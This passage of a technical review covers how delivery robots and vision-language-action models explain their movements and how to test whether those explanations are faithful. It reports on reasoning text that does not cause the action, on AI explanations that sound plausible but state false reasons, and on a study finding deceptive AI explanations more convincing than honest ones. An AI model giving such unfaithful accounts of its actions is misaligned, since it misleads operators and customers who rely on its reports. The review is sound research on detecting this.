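The delays come from very different equipment. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues ran an openly available model with 20 billion parameters on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and timed it only informally. The camera system ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and sent its text to a remote model, with a delay of 6 to 51 seconds. A pavement robot at 4 mph travels about 36 metres in 20 seconds, so it would be well past a bystander before the explanation began. The guide dog's small model can produce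 a message every two or three seconds, but that is the interval between requests, not a measured delay.

Better hardware and smaller models will reduce these times, and a customer who asks about a finished trip may not mind waiting 10 seconds. A remote model also needs a connection, whereas a template works without one. Running costs depend on how often the robot speaks. At one message every three seconds, the lunch robot would make about 100 requests to the model during its five-minute trip, but only one if it waited until the customer asked.

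The main argument for language models is their flexibility. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested this by asking the model to shorten its explanations. At the medium level of detail, the average length fell from 110 words to 63, while word similarity to the original fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. But shortening a customer's message risks losing important facts. The lunch message might become "Coming through the park to avoid a crowd", which leaves out the time of the report. The program should mark that time as a fact the model has to keep.

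People may also prefer a language model's wording. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants compared explanations of what a simulated medic or engineer was doing. They found the model's explanations significantly more helpful than templates filled from the same description of the behaviour. They didn't prefer explanations written by people to the model's. However, the templates often mentioned unhelpful details, such as "not in room", while the model and the human writers tended to pick the same features. Part of the model's advantage may have come from choosing better facts, and a template that left out the unhelpful ones might have done as well.

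### Keeping the model to the facts

A language model can add errors even when the robot's data is correct. It can invent an object. *Social-LLaVA* (Payandeh, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4V described two people walking away from a robot in a narrow passage, when the image showed one person walking towards it. GPT-4V is now old, and newer models probably read such scenes better. But better vision wouldn't help with a wrong cause, such as the battery in the lunch robot's log, because the planner's reason isn't visible in any image. A model can also express false certainty, for example by stating "Mill Street was crowded" as fact when the robot had only a report.

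The simplest precaution is to restrict what the model receives. If the program sends only the five entries about Park Path, with no image, the model has no lamps or trees to present as reasons. It could still add something it has learned about parks in general, so the instructions should forbid that. The drawback is that the model can't answer questions about anything outside the list. If the customer asks whether the robot saw her neighbour's cat, the model should say that the list doesn't include that information.

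The program can also require the model to give the entry numbers behind each statement:

| Statement | Entries given |
|---|---|
| I took Park Path instead of Mill Street. | 1, 2 |
| Mill Street was reported as crowded at 12:10. | 3, 5 |
| The park is also better lit. | None |

It then removes the third statement before sending the message. This catches a reason that has no entry, but a model could also wrongly attach entry 3 to the sentence about lighting. Catching that error requires comparing each statement with its entry once the text is finished.

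A fixed vocabulary is stricter. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation. A program can set the probability of all forbidden continuations to zero, so the model has to choose from the rest. The model can't break this limit, unlike the guide dog's eight-word instruction. In the strictest version, the model chooses only a reason from a list, such as crowding, slope, closure or an operator's command, and a template supplies the sentence. The list has to include "unknown", or the model will have to give a false reason when the real one is missing.

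Numbers need similar protection. The model can write "Mill Street had (amount) of crowding" and the program can fill in the amount from entry 3, so the model can't change 100 metres to 1,000.

The program can limit false certainty by wording each fact according to its source. The two blind and visually impaired participants in the guide dog study trusted definite language, so adding "probably" to every sentence would remove something they valued. The lunch robot can state its own choice as fact and name the source of its reason: "I took Park Path because another robot reported a crowd at 12:10."

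For the most common reasons, a company can use the language model before the robots leave the depot to write several versions of each template, in plain language and in as many languages as customers need. People check the templates once, and the robot fills in the gaps during the trip. The robot can't answer unexpected questions this way, but the customer gets a readable sentence within milliseconds, and the model can't make up a reason along the way.

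## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Several programs help produce a message such as "Your robot is avoiding a crowd." One saves the planner's figures, another picks out the term that decided the path, and another writes the sentence. Any of them can introduce an error that the customer can't notice, so the company has to test its messages against the decisions they describe.

### Where the reason gets lost

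The program that explains a movement may not have the data that produced it. In the robot guide dog built by Young and colleagues, the language model received obstacles and waypoints but none of the planner's costs, and the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One participant noticed the mismatch and was less satisfied with the robot's comments, but a wrong reason for a real turn would have been much harder to notice.

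A surrogate can differ from the program it imitates. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers the known problems of LIME, the method that coloured obstacles on the indoor robot's map. LIME's model may be too simple to match the original program, and repeated runs can give different explanations. Because LIME was too slow, Halilović and Krivić trained a neural network to imitate its pictures. The network's pictures therefore approximate LIME's own approximation of the planner.

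The wording of an explanation can add a cause or leave one out. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that explains the choices of a policy playing a computer game. Its draft mixed claims based on an attribution method with claims from its own knowledge of the game, and some of these failed when the system tested them. The model used by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues removed most of the words from its longest narratives. Such cuts could remove the fact that decided the choice, and their similarity score gives that fact no special weight.

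The robot can also move on before its reason arrives. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, describe a pavement robot whose planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second. A vision-language model looks at a camera image with numbered paths drawn on it, picks one and writes down its reasoning. This takes one to three seconds, in which the lunch robot would travel about two to five metres. By then the planner has new paths, so the robot uses the model's pick only to adjust their scores:

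score = planner's score + λ × w × similarity to the model's pick

w = e^(−age ÷ τ)

Here λ sets the model's influence, age is the time since the robot sent the image, and τ is typically three to five seconds. Similarity is 0 for a path that matches the pick and negative for any other.

Suppose the model picked the left path to give a pedestrian more room. The planner scores the left path at 2.0 and the right path at 2.6. The right path has a similarity of −1, λ is 1, and τ is 4 seconds.

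| Age of the pick | w | Left | Right | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.78 | 2.00 | 1.82 | Left |
| 3 s | 0.47 | 2.00 | 2.13 | Right |

When the robot follows the older pick, it goes right even though its latest stored reason is for going left. Peng and colleagues use the model to steer the robot, not to explain its movements to bystanders. If a company displayed the model's reasoning on the robot, the display would sometimes explain a movement the robot didn't make.

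### Comparing the message with the record

The cheapest test is to split a message into claims and compare each one with the log.

| Claim | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot reported 100 crowded metres on Mill Street | Robot 9, 12:10, 100 m | Supported |
| The park adds 120 metres | 520 m against 400 m | Supported |
| Mill Street was still crowded at 12:22 | No report after 12:10 | Unsupported |
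| The park was more crowded than Mill Street | 0 m against 100 m | Contradicted |

A program can do this by comparing numbers instead of words, so it catches the reversed comparison in the last row, which a word-similarity test would have missed.

The record check can't show which of the true facts decided the choice. "I took the park because my battery was at 58%" would pass if the program checked only the battery level. The log therefore needs the planner's comparison of the two routes, saved when the planner made the choice. If a language model wrote that entry afterwards, the check would only compare one guess with another. If an operator turned the robot round and her command is missing from the log, a false explanation based on path costs may still agree with every entry.

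### Changing the stated reason

In an intervention, an engineer changes the condition given as the reason, keeps everything else the same, and runs the decision again. For the lunch robot, the engineer can use a saved copy of the 12:22 map.

| Change to the saved map | Mill Street | Park Path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 580 | Park Path |
| Clear the crowd | 460 | 580 | Mill Street |
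| Darken the park | 660 | 580 | Park Path |
| Reduce the crowd to 80 metres | 620 | 580 | Park Path |

Clearing the crowd changes the chosen route, so the crowd made the difference. Darkening the park does not change the route, so "I took Park Path because it is better lit" is a false explanation, even if the path is better lit. Brandão and colleagues' explanations can be tested this way because each one lists the map changes that would make the other route the best. Anyone with the planner can make those changes and see whether the route switches.

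In the last row, the crowd is the real reason for the route, but a reduction of 20 metres is too small to change it. A tester who tried only this intervention would wrongly reject a faithful explanation.

Backup reasons cause a similar error, as with the scooter parked behind the pram. If Mill Street had been both crowded and closed for repairs, each obstacle would have been sufficient to rule out the street by itself, but neither would have been necessary, because the other would still have ruled it out.

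*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) searches for both kinds of cause by rerunning simulations with changed obstacles. It compares its search for necessary causes against random changes and another method, DeCaF, in settings with 15 to 19 obstacles and budgets of 100 to 300 simulation runs. It measures how often the altered scenes are valid counterfactuals and how far they are from the original. The distance matters because removing all the people, bins and parked scooters from a street may well change the robot's path, but it doesn't identify the obstacle responsible.

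Interventions are harder to interpret with a learned policy. If an engineer cuts the trees out of the church drone's depth image, the blank patch left behind is unlike anything in the network's training. If the drone then turns differently, it could be reacting to the patch rather than to the absence of the trees. Moving the trees in a simulator and rendering a new image is more reliable, though it takes more work.

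Kim and colleagues automated this kind of test for explanations written by a language model. Their system splits a draft into claims and finds the evidence for each one. If the evidence is weak, it edits the game situation and runs the policy again. For example, if the draft says the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe. The system deletes or rewrites claims that fail, and drops or qualifies claims it can't settle.

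The researchers tested the system on 41 questions about three policies trained for the same game. One policy looked for diamonds, one collected items and one avoided attacking monsters. To score an explanation, they had the language model that wrote it derive five predictions from it, such as what the player would do without a certain tool. They then ran the policy to see which predictions came true.

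| How the explanation was written | Share of predictions correct | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools, then a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools, then a test of each claim | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely improved the score, while testing the claims more than doubled it. The explanations were all nearly perfectly fluent, so a reader couldn't have identified the better ones by their style. Even with testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

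The comparison somewhat favours the tested version, because the system improved its explanations using the same kind of edited situation that the researchers used to score them. Kim and colleagues also did not give the untested version the same number of extra runs of the policy to learn from. Testing raised the text processed per question from about 14,900 tokens (words or parts of words) to 38,700. A delivery company might accept that increase when answering a complaint, but probably not when explaining every swerve.

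*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) scores explanations that highlight parts of a robot's camera image as it follows spoken or written directions through a building. One score measures whether the highlighted parts support the action the policy chose, another measures whether they fit the meaning of the instruction, and an overall score combines the two. The overall score could penalise a faithful explanation. For example, if the instruction is "go to the sofa" but the policy follows the edge of the carpet, a faithful explanation highlights the carpet and gets a low score for fitting the instruction.

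### When a surrogate picks the same action

The usual test of a surrogate is how often it chooses the same action as the original model. The church drone's decision tree agreed with the original network 93% of the time, but it could still have given the room on the left as the reason for a move when the network was following the sun.

Suppose that in 95 of 100 test turns, the side with more room is also the sunnier side. The network and the tree will then agree on those 95 turns, even if one chooses by room and the other by sunlight. Only the other five turns can show the difference. An engineer would learn more from 50 simulated turns with the sun on the cramped side than from another 1,000 ordinary ones.

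Even complete agreement in decisions doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to copy the same expert decisions, starting each from different random weights. A checking program then worked out every situation each network could reach and what it would do there. Some networks behaved identically in all of them, but when the researchers ranked the inputs by how strongly they affected the output, the rankings differed between these networks. One might depend mostly on fuel, for example, and another on position.

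These rankings are approximate, so the method could account for some of the difference. But Gross and colleagues also tested the networks in surroundings their training hadn't covered, and groups of networks deciding together were more robust than single ones. That could not have happened if the networks had still agreed on everything. A surrogate that matches a drone perfectly over the depot's test field may therefore give reasons that don't hold in a crosswind.

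### Why trust ratings measure something else

Many studies of robot explanations ask people how satisfied they were or how much they trusted the robot. These ratings measure how plausible an explanation sounds. A customer who gives five stars to "better lit" as the reason for a route can't see the planner, so she can't judge whether the reason is true.

User ratings can reveal errors in an explanation that people can see. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people simulated rides in a self-driving car and introduced errors into its explanations. The driving was the same in every condition, but people rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations were wrong. A thesis on the same study, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reports that people's preference for relying on the car, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged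 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with a low level of error and 1.60 with a high level.

This is good evidence that visible errors in an explanation make good driving seem worse, and that people judge driving partly by the explanation that comes with it. A company could benefit from this, because a plausible but false explanation may also make poor driving seem better, although the experiment didn't test that.

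*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* found in an experiment on robot routes that people placed more trust in explanations that described more of the route, even when the researchers had told them that only the points in the shorter version mattered for reaching the goal. A company that chose its messages based on trust ratings would therefore end up adding unnecessary detail.

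Higher ratings don't guarantee better decisions either. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes missions in which people worked with a robot that checked buildings for threats. Some had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera. People with the perfect robot rated it more highly, but didn't necessarily perform better after accounting for the robot's accuracy. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions, so decisions are more useful to measure than ratings.

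The clearest evidence that explanations can make falsehoods convincing comes from outside robotics. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

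It can be just as hard to judge a delivery robot's reasons by reading them. In two examples from Peng and colleagues, the vision-language model gave nearly identical reasoning for its choice of path. At a junction, the path it chose ended 3.2 metres closer to where a human driver had gone than the planner's path did. On an ordinary straight stretch, the path it chose ended 4.5 metres further away than the planner's. Someone who read only the reasoning would have had no reason to accept one choice and reject the other.

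### Predicting what the robot will do next

One way to test an explanation is to ask the customer to predict what the robot will do in similar situations. If the explanation gives the real reason for the robot's choice, it should help her predict correctly. Researchers call this simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

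NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The numerator is the improvement in prediction accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. Suppose people see the time and crowding for 100 future lunch trips and guess the route correctly for 60. After reading that the robot avoids crowds, they get 80 right, so NSG is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Another group reads that the robot prefers well-lit paths and wrongly expects it to go through the park at night. If their score falls from 60 to 50, NSG is −0.10 ÷ 0.40, or −0.25. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the explanation didn't help.

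Mayne and colleagues used the score to test language models that explained their own answers. A model received a short description, such as a patient's age and symptoms, then answered a yes-or-no question about it and gave its reasons. Another model, the predictor, guessed how the first would answer the question for a second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The second case was a real one from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two details. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors.

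Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSG values from 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG varied widely by subject and was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. For the ten models in their detailed table, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

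An explanation can pass a prediction test and still give the wrong reason. "The robot avoids streets with busy cafés" might help a customer predict routes almost as well as the real reason would, because busy cafés draw crowds. But the planner has no entry for cafés, and closing them on the saved map while leaving the crowd in place wouldn't change the route. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. "580 is less than 660" is the planner's actual comparison, but it wouldn't help anyone predict tomorrow's route.

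General knowledge can inflate prediction scores too, as Kim and colleagues found with software that classified people from tables of data, for example by whether they had diabetes. A language model with no tools for examining the software scored 0.74 for faithfulness, where guessing would score 0.5. It could often do this just by knowing about diabetes. The researchers then removed the most important piece of data, such as blood glucose, and retrained the software. The model's score fell to 0.60 in their table, or 0.68 in their text, while the version that tested its claims stayed at about 0.7. NSG reduces this problem by subtracting what the predictor could guess without the explanation.

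### The dispute over self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues conclude that a language model's explanations of its own answers are imperfect but worth keeping. They also report positive results from a parallel study, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). That study is useful here because it tested human predictors as well as language models.

Their more ambitious claim is that models have some special knowledge of their own reasons. To test it, they replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse:

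| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points was consistent, so it is probably real. But a model without access to the first model's workings achieved about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. The highest NSG was also on a diabetes dataset that Kim and colleagues used when warning about general knowledge. An explanation could raise the score there merely by prompting the predictor to use medical knowledge, even though NSG subtracts the starting accuracy.

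Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, and argue that existing tests don't suit them. They say a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, and that asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Many existing tests delete or replace words in the input and check whether the output changes. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, and a missing comma can change its answer. Removing words may also make the input so unnatural that the model refuses to respond or falls back on general knowledge.

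These are serious objections to deleting words, but they are weaker against NSG. Mayne and colleagues used real cases instead of damaged text, and reached the same conclusions with differently worded prompts. They also measured the effect of inconsistent answers for two models. Even a predictor given each model's most likely answer to every question would have scored an NSG of only 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. The actual scores were about 35%, so inconsistency explains some of the shortfall but not most. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss this kind of test in detail, explaining in a footnote that they consider simulatability to be rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

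They recommend judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. This is a sensible addition, but a faithfulness test is still needed because they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. One of their examples supports testing by intervention. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to certain words, but removing those words doesn't change the answer, they accept that the explanation may well be unfaithful.

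Part of the disagreement is about what "faithfulness" means. *RFEval* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition. It tests whether a model's reasoning and answer take a consistent position, and whether inserting opposing reasoning changes what follows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, which a tester can assess from the model's written reasoning, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence that the reasoning helped to cause the action. NSG is evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

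Most of the objections to the tests don't apply to the lunch robot's route planner. It returns the same total every time for the same map and weights, and it has no general knowledge to use in place of the missing information when a tester removes the crowd from the map. If a planner picks paths at random, the tester can run each version of the map many times and compare how often the robot takes each route. An engineer who can rerun the planner should do so before relying on a prediction score.

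The evidence for self-knowledge also doesn't apply when a language model only puts the planner's decision into words, because that model is explaining another program, as the outside models did in the swapping experiment. Those models' explanations helped predictors almost as much as the originals' did, so a delivery company could get a good NSG from a language model that had guessed the reason from the street scene.

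Where a language model does help choose the path, as in the system by Peng and colleagues, its reasons may help people predict its choices, but a tester would have to repeat each run and vary the prompt before drawing conclusions from a changed answer. NSG is also an average, as Mayne and colleagues point out. An operator couldn't use a score of 35% over thousands of trips to decide whether to believe the explanation from a robot that has just turned back in front of a school. To check that explanation, she would have to rerun the decision from the saved data without the obstacle named in the explanation.

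## Robots that reason in words before they move

Some newer robots write a few sentences before each movement. If the lunch robot worked this way, its log for the swerve round the pram might contain:

"A pram is standing on the right half of the path. There is room to pass it on the left. Bear left."

Robots that reason in words usually run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into movements. Before the robot moves, the model writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. They borrowed the idea from language models, which often do better on hard problems when they write out the steps.

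The network writes the text piece by piece, as a language model does, basing each piece on the images, the instruction and the text so far. When the text is finished, the network outputs a movement, often as a list of waypoints to reach at set times. The robot starts to move, its cameras send new images, and the process repeats.

The same network writes a reason and then chooses the robot's movement. This gives a company a possible explanation without fitting a decision tree or asking a second language model to describe a decision it had no part in. But the reason may not affect the movement, even though the network writes it first.

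### How a movement can bypass the text

The probability that the network writes a certain text and then makes a certain movement is the product of two factors:

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here o is the observation (the images and the instruction), z is the text, a is the movement, and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is for writing the text and the second is for choosing the movement. Because the second factor includes o as well as z, the network can choose the movement directly from the images without using the text it has just written.

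Suppose an engineer measured how often the lunch robot bears left with each combination of text and image:

| Text | Pram in the image | No pram in the image |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass the pram on the left" | 95% | 10% |
| "Keep straight on" | 90% | 5% |

When there is a pram, this robot writes the first text and bears left, so the text in its log matches its movement. But the text has almost no effect on that movement. Swapping the text changes the chance of bearing left by only 5 percentage points, while removing the pram from the image changes it by 85.

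*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, published in July 2026 by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, sets out what a policy without this bypass would look like. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and the name of a manoeuvre (z₃). In the strictest case, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(z, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

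The observation now appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the movement only through the text. The two columns in the table above would then be identical.

A delivery robot could hardly meet this condition in full, because "bear left" doesn't specify how many centimetres, and the robot needs the image to work that out. A more realistic requirement is that the text should determine any choice it states, such as which side of the pram the robot passes, while the image determines the rest.

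*ARC* (2026) looked for the bypass inside robot models that have an "action expert", a separate part of the network that outputs the movement. With two common kinds of training text, the action expert gave most of its attention to the image and little to the text. (Attention weights control how much each part of the input feeds into the next calculation.) Training can produce this result because a network can learn to write the required text while still predicting movements from the image. With a different format, which connects the current situation to the effect the movement should have, the action expert gave the text much more attention. Attention is only indirect evidence, because it shows where the action expert gets its input but not whether a different text would have changed the movement.

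### Who wrote the reasons in the training data

Recordings of people driving or flying rarely include their reasons, so researchers often have another model write them. For each recorded drive, Foutter and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a camera image with the driver's path over the next six seconds drawn on it, an overhead plot of the same path and a chart of the car's speed. Gemini then wrote a justification for the manoeuvre. They told it not to mention the drawn path, the plot or the chart.

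The driver may have slowed down because of a noise from the engine, but Gemini could only cite things in the picture that would justify slowing down. It produced these explanations after the fact, given the outcome but not the driver's actual reasons, and the driving model learns to imitate them. The driving model may still learn to use its text when it chooses a path, but a sensible, fluent reason is weak evidence that it does, because it was trained to write that way.

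### Helpful text is not always faithful

A robot may drive better because it writes text, even if the text doesn't give its real reasons. For example, learning to write "a pram is standing on the path" could make the network better at detecting prams, which could help the part that steers even if that part doesn't use the sentence. Foutter and colleagues call text "functional" if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful.

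The researchers tested whether reasoning text that fits the scene goes with a more accurate path. On 200 samples, they compared two versions of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator looked at the camera image and judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted a path closer to the human driver's.

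If better reasoning caused the better driving, the path should have improved mainly where the text did. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in those cases, but it also improved where both texts were equally poor, and even where the annotator preferred the text from before the extra training. When the two texts were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair for 200 samples split into several small groups.

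### Five checks on a driving model

They then built a measure of their own. It takes the steps from image to movement and checks five pairs of them for consistency. On Park Path, the checks could fail like this:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The text mentions a pram, but the image shows a bin |
| Scene description and justification | The description mentions only a pram, but the justification is about a dog |
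| Justification and named manoeuvre | The justification is to pass on the left, but the manoeuvre is "stop" |
| Named manoeuvre and waypoints | The manoeuvre is "bear left", but the waypoints go straight on |
| Justification and waypoints | The justification is to slow down for the pram, but the waypoints speed up |

The last check is needed in addition to the third and fourth because a manoeuvre label omits much about the path. "Bear left" fits a path that speeds past the pram, and only the last check would catch the conflict if the text says the robot will slow down. A text counts as consistent overall only if it passes all five checks.

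Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the texts. Four people also labelled 100 of them, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. That agreement is good enough for large-scale scoring but would be a weak basis for judging any single text.

Foutter and colleagues used Gemini's labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. Its 40,000 training examples included texts the researchers deliberately corrupted, for instance by swapping in a part from another record. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 87%.

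The critic then became part of the reward for a driving model:

reward = −(path error) + sum over the five checks of log c

Here c is the critic's estimate of the probability that the pair is consistent, and path error is the average distance from the human driver's path. Another term rewarded the correct format. If the critic is certain that a pair is consistent, log c is 0 and the reward is not reduced. At a probability of one half, log c is −0.69, and at one in a hundred it is −4.6, so one clear contradiction lowers the reward more than several doubtful passages do.

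The researchers trained on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Share of texts that pass | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on path error | Trained on path error and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
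| Manoeuvre and waypoints | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and waypoints | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.32 |

The critic raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased path error by about 4%. Nearly four in ten texts still failed at least one check.

The last two steps of the text, justification and manoeuvre, agreed at least 95% of the time in every version. Most failures were mismatches between the text and the image or between the text and the movement. Someone reading the text in a log would also need the image and the path to detect them.

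Another model, rewarded for writing texts that matched the reasoning in the training data, scored 57.5% overall and did better than the critic-trained model on the first two checks, where the critic itself was least accurate. The final scores are also slightly biased toward the critic-trained model, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results.

### Sixty-six hazards that were never there

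Ordinary traffic is an easy test because "keep to the lane" is usually both the right text and the right movement. Foutter and colleagues therefore used Gemini to add a hazard to images of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. A faithful model should mention the hazard and change its path because of it.

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, and they match |
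|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match the reasoning in the data | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model produced a matching response in five scenes, and each of the others did so in three. Foutter and colleagues correctly describe this as 1.6 times the score of Alpamayo, but the difference is only two scenes.

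Comparing the columns is more informative. The best model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but in 16 of them the text did not give a matching reason. The opposite happened in a scene with an added cyclist. The model trained on path error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, while Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. An operator reading either text would have believed the car was slowing down or yielding for the cyclist.

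None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, and Gemini was again the judge, so Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough signal, not a measure of driving ability. The models also predicted paths without driving them, so the tests could not show whether they would have corrected themselves a moment later.

### Why a consistent text can still be unfaithful

If the text determined every movement and the judge made no mistakes, every text would pass all five checks. A failed check is therefore good evidence that something other than the text influenced the movement. Passing all five doesn't prove that the text determined the movement. The lunch robot in the first table would pass every time, because there is a pram, the text mentions it, the manoeuvre is "bear left" and the waypoints go left. But it would still have gone left nine times out of ten if the text had been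 "Keep straight on".

Training with a critic doesn't remove this problem, because the critic compares finished outputs. A network could get the full reward by choosing the path from the image and learning to write text that fits that path. To find out whether the text affects the path, an experimenter has to change the text and keep the image the same.

### Changing the words and watching the arm

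Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, published in October, did this with a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. The arm runs on a model called DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new text before every ten steps of movement. The researchers replaced the text before the model could use it and ran the same 100 tasks each time:

| Text the arm received | Tasks completed | Changed gripper commands |
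|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | (baseline) |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Chosen action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The arm did no worse with nonsense reasoning than with correct reasoning. No other row differed significantly from the first in task success, but with 100 tasks the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

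The last column shows that the text had some effect. Across all the replacements, including some not in the table, the gripper command differed from the original in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited stretches. Some of these differences may be indirect, because once a run diverges from the original, the robot faces different situations later. But the changes had little to do with the meaning of the text. Swapping "grasp" and "release" should have affected the gripper most, but it changed fewer commands than gibberish did.

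Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper followed the arm's own, unaltered texts. When a text described a grasp or a release, the fingers moved the right way during the next ten steps 9.0% of the time and the wrong way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, they moved no more than 2 millimetres. Some of this stillness is consistent with the text, because "pick up the cream cheese" can be a fair description while the arm is still reaching for it. The wrong movements are harder to reconcile with the text. When the text described a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

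The same researchers built a program that steers a model towards correct reasoning while it writes. For the arm, this raised the share of correct statements about whether it was holding something from 69% to 90%, which would have given an operator a more accurate description of the scene. But the arm's success rate over 1,509 tasks did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

### When changing the words does change the movement

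Alpamayo 1.5 responded differently in the same study. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this text with one about the yellow arrow, the car slowed to a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the text reduced the number with a collision from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). On the full set of 888 drives, the reduction was too small to be reliable.

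*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for another driving model. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a wrong text and kept the images the same, its F1 score for navigation decisions, which reflects both missed and false decisions, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Unlike the arm, this model clearly depended on the content of its text.

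They also propose a measure of that dependence:

contribution of the text = log p(decision | image, text) − log p(decision | image, blanked text)

If blanking the text lowers the lunch robot's chance of bearing left from 95% to 90%, the contribution is 0.05, which is close to zero. If it lowers the chance to 10%, the contribution is 2.25. A company could calculate this for thousands of stored decisions to see how much its robots rely on what they write.

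In some tasks, though, the arm's written reasoning does affect its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested the same DeepThinkVLA on tasks where only the words, not the picture, reveal the goal. The researchers corrupted the instruction, then gave the arm the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corrupted instruction.

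The arm can therefore follow its written reasoning when it has no better source of information. In the October experiment, the instruction was intact, so the text usually had little to add. A delivery robot might behave the same way. Its text could matter when it looks for "the blue door behind the garage" but have almost no effect when it swerves round a pram in full view. The company would then have to test the two kinds of decision separately, because a good result for finding doors would not show that the text also affects swerves.

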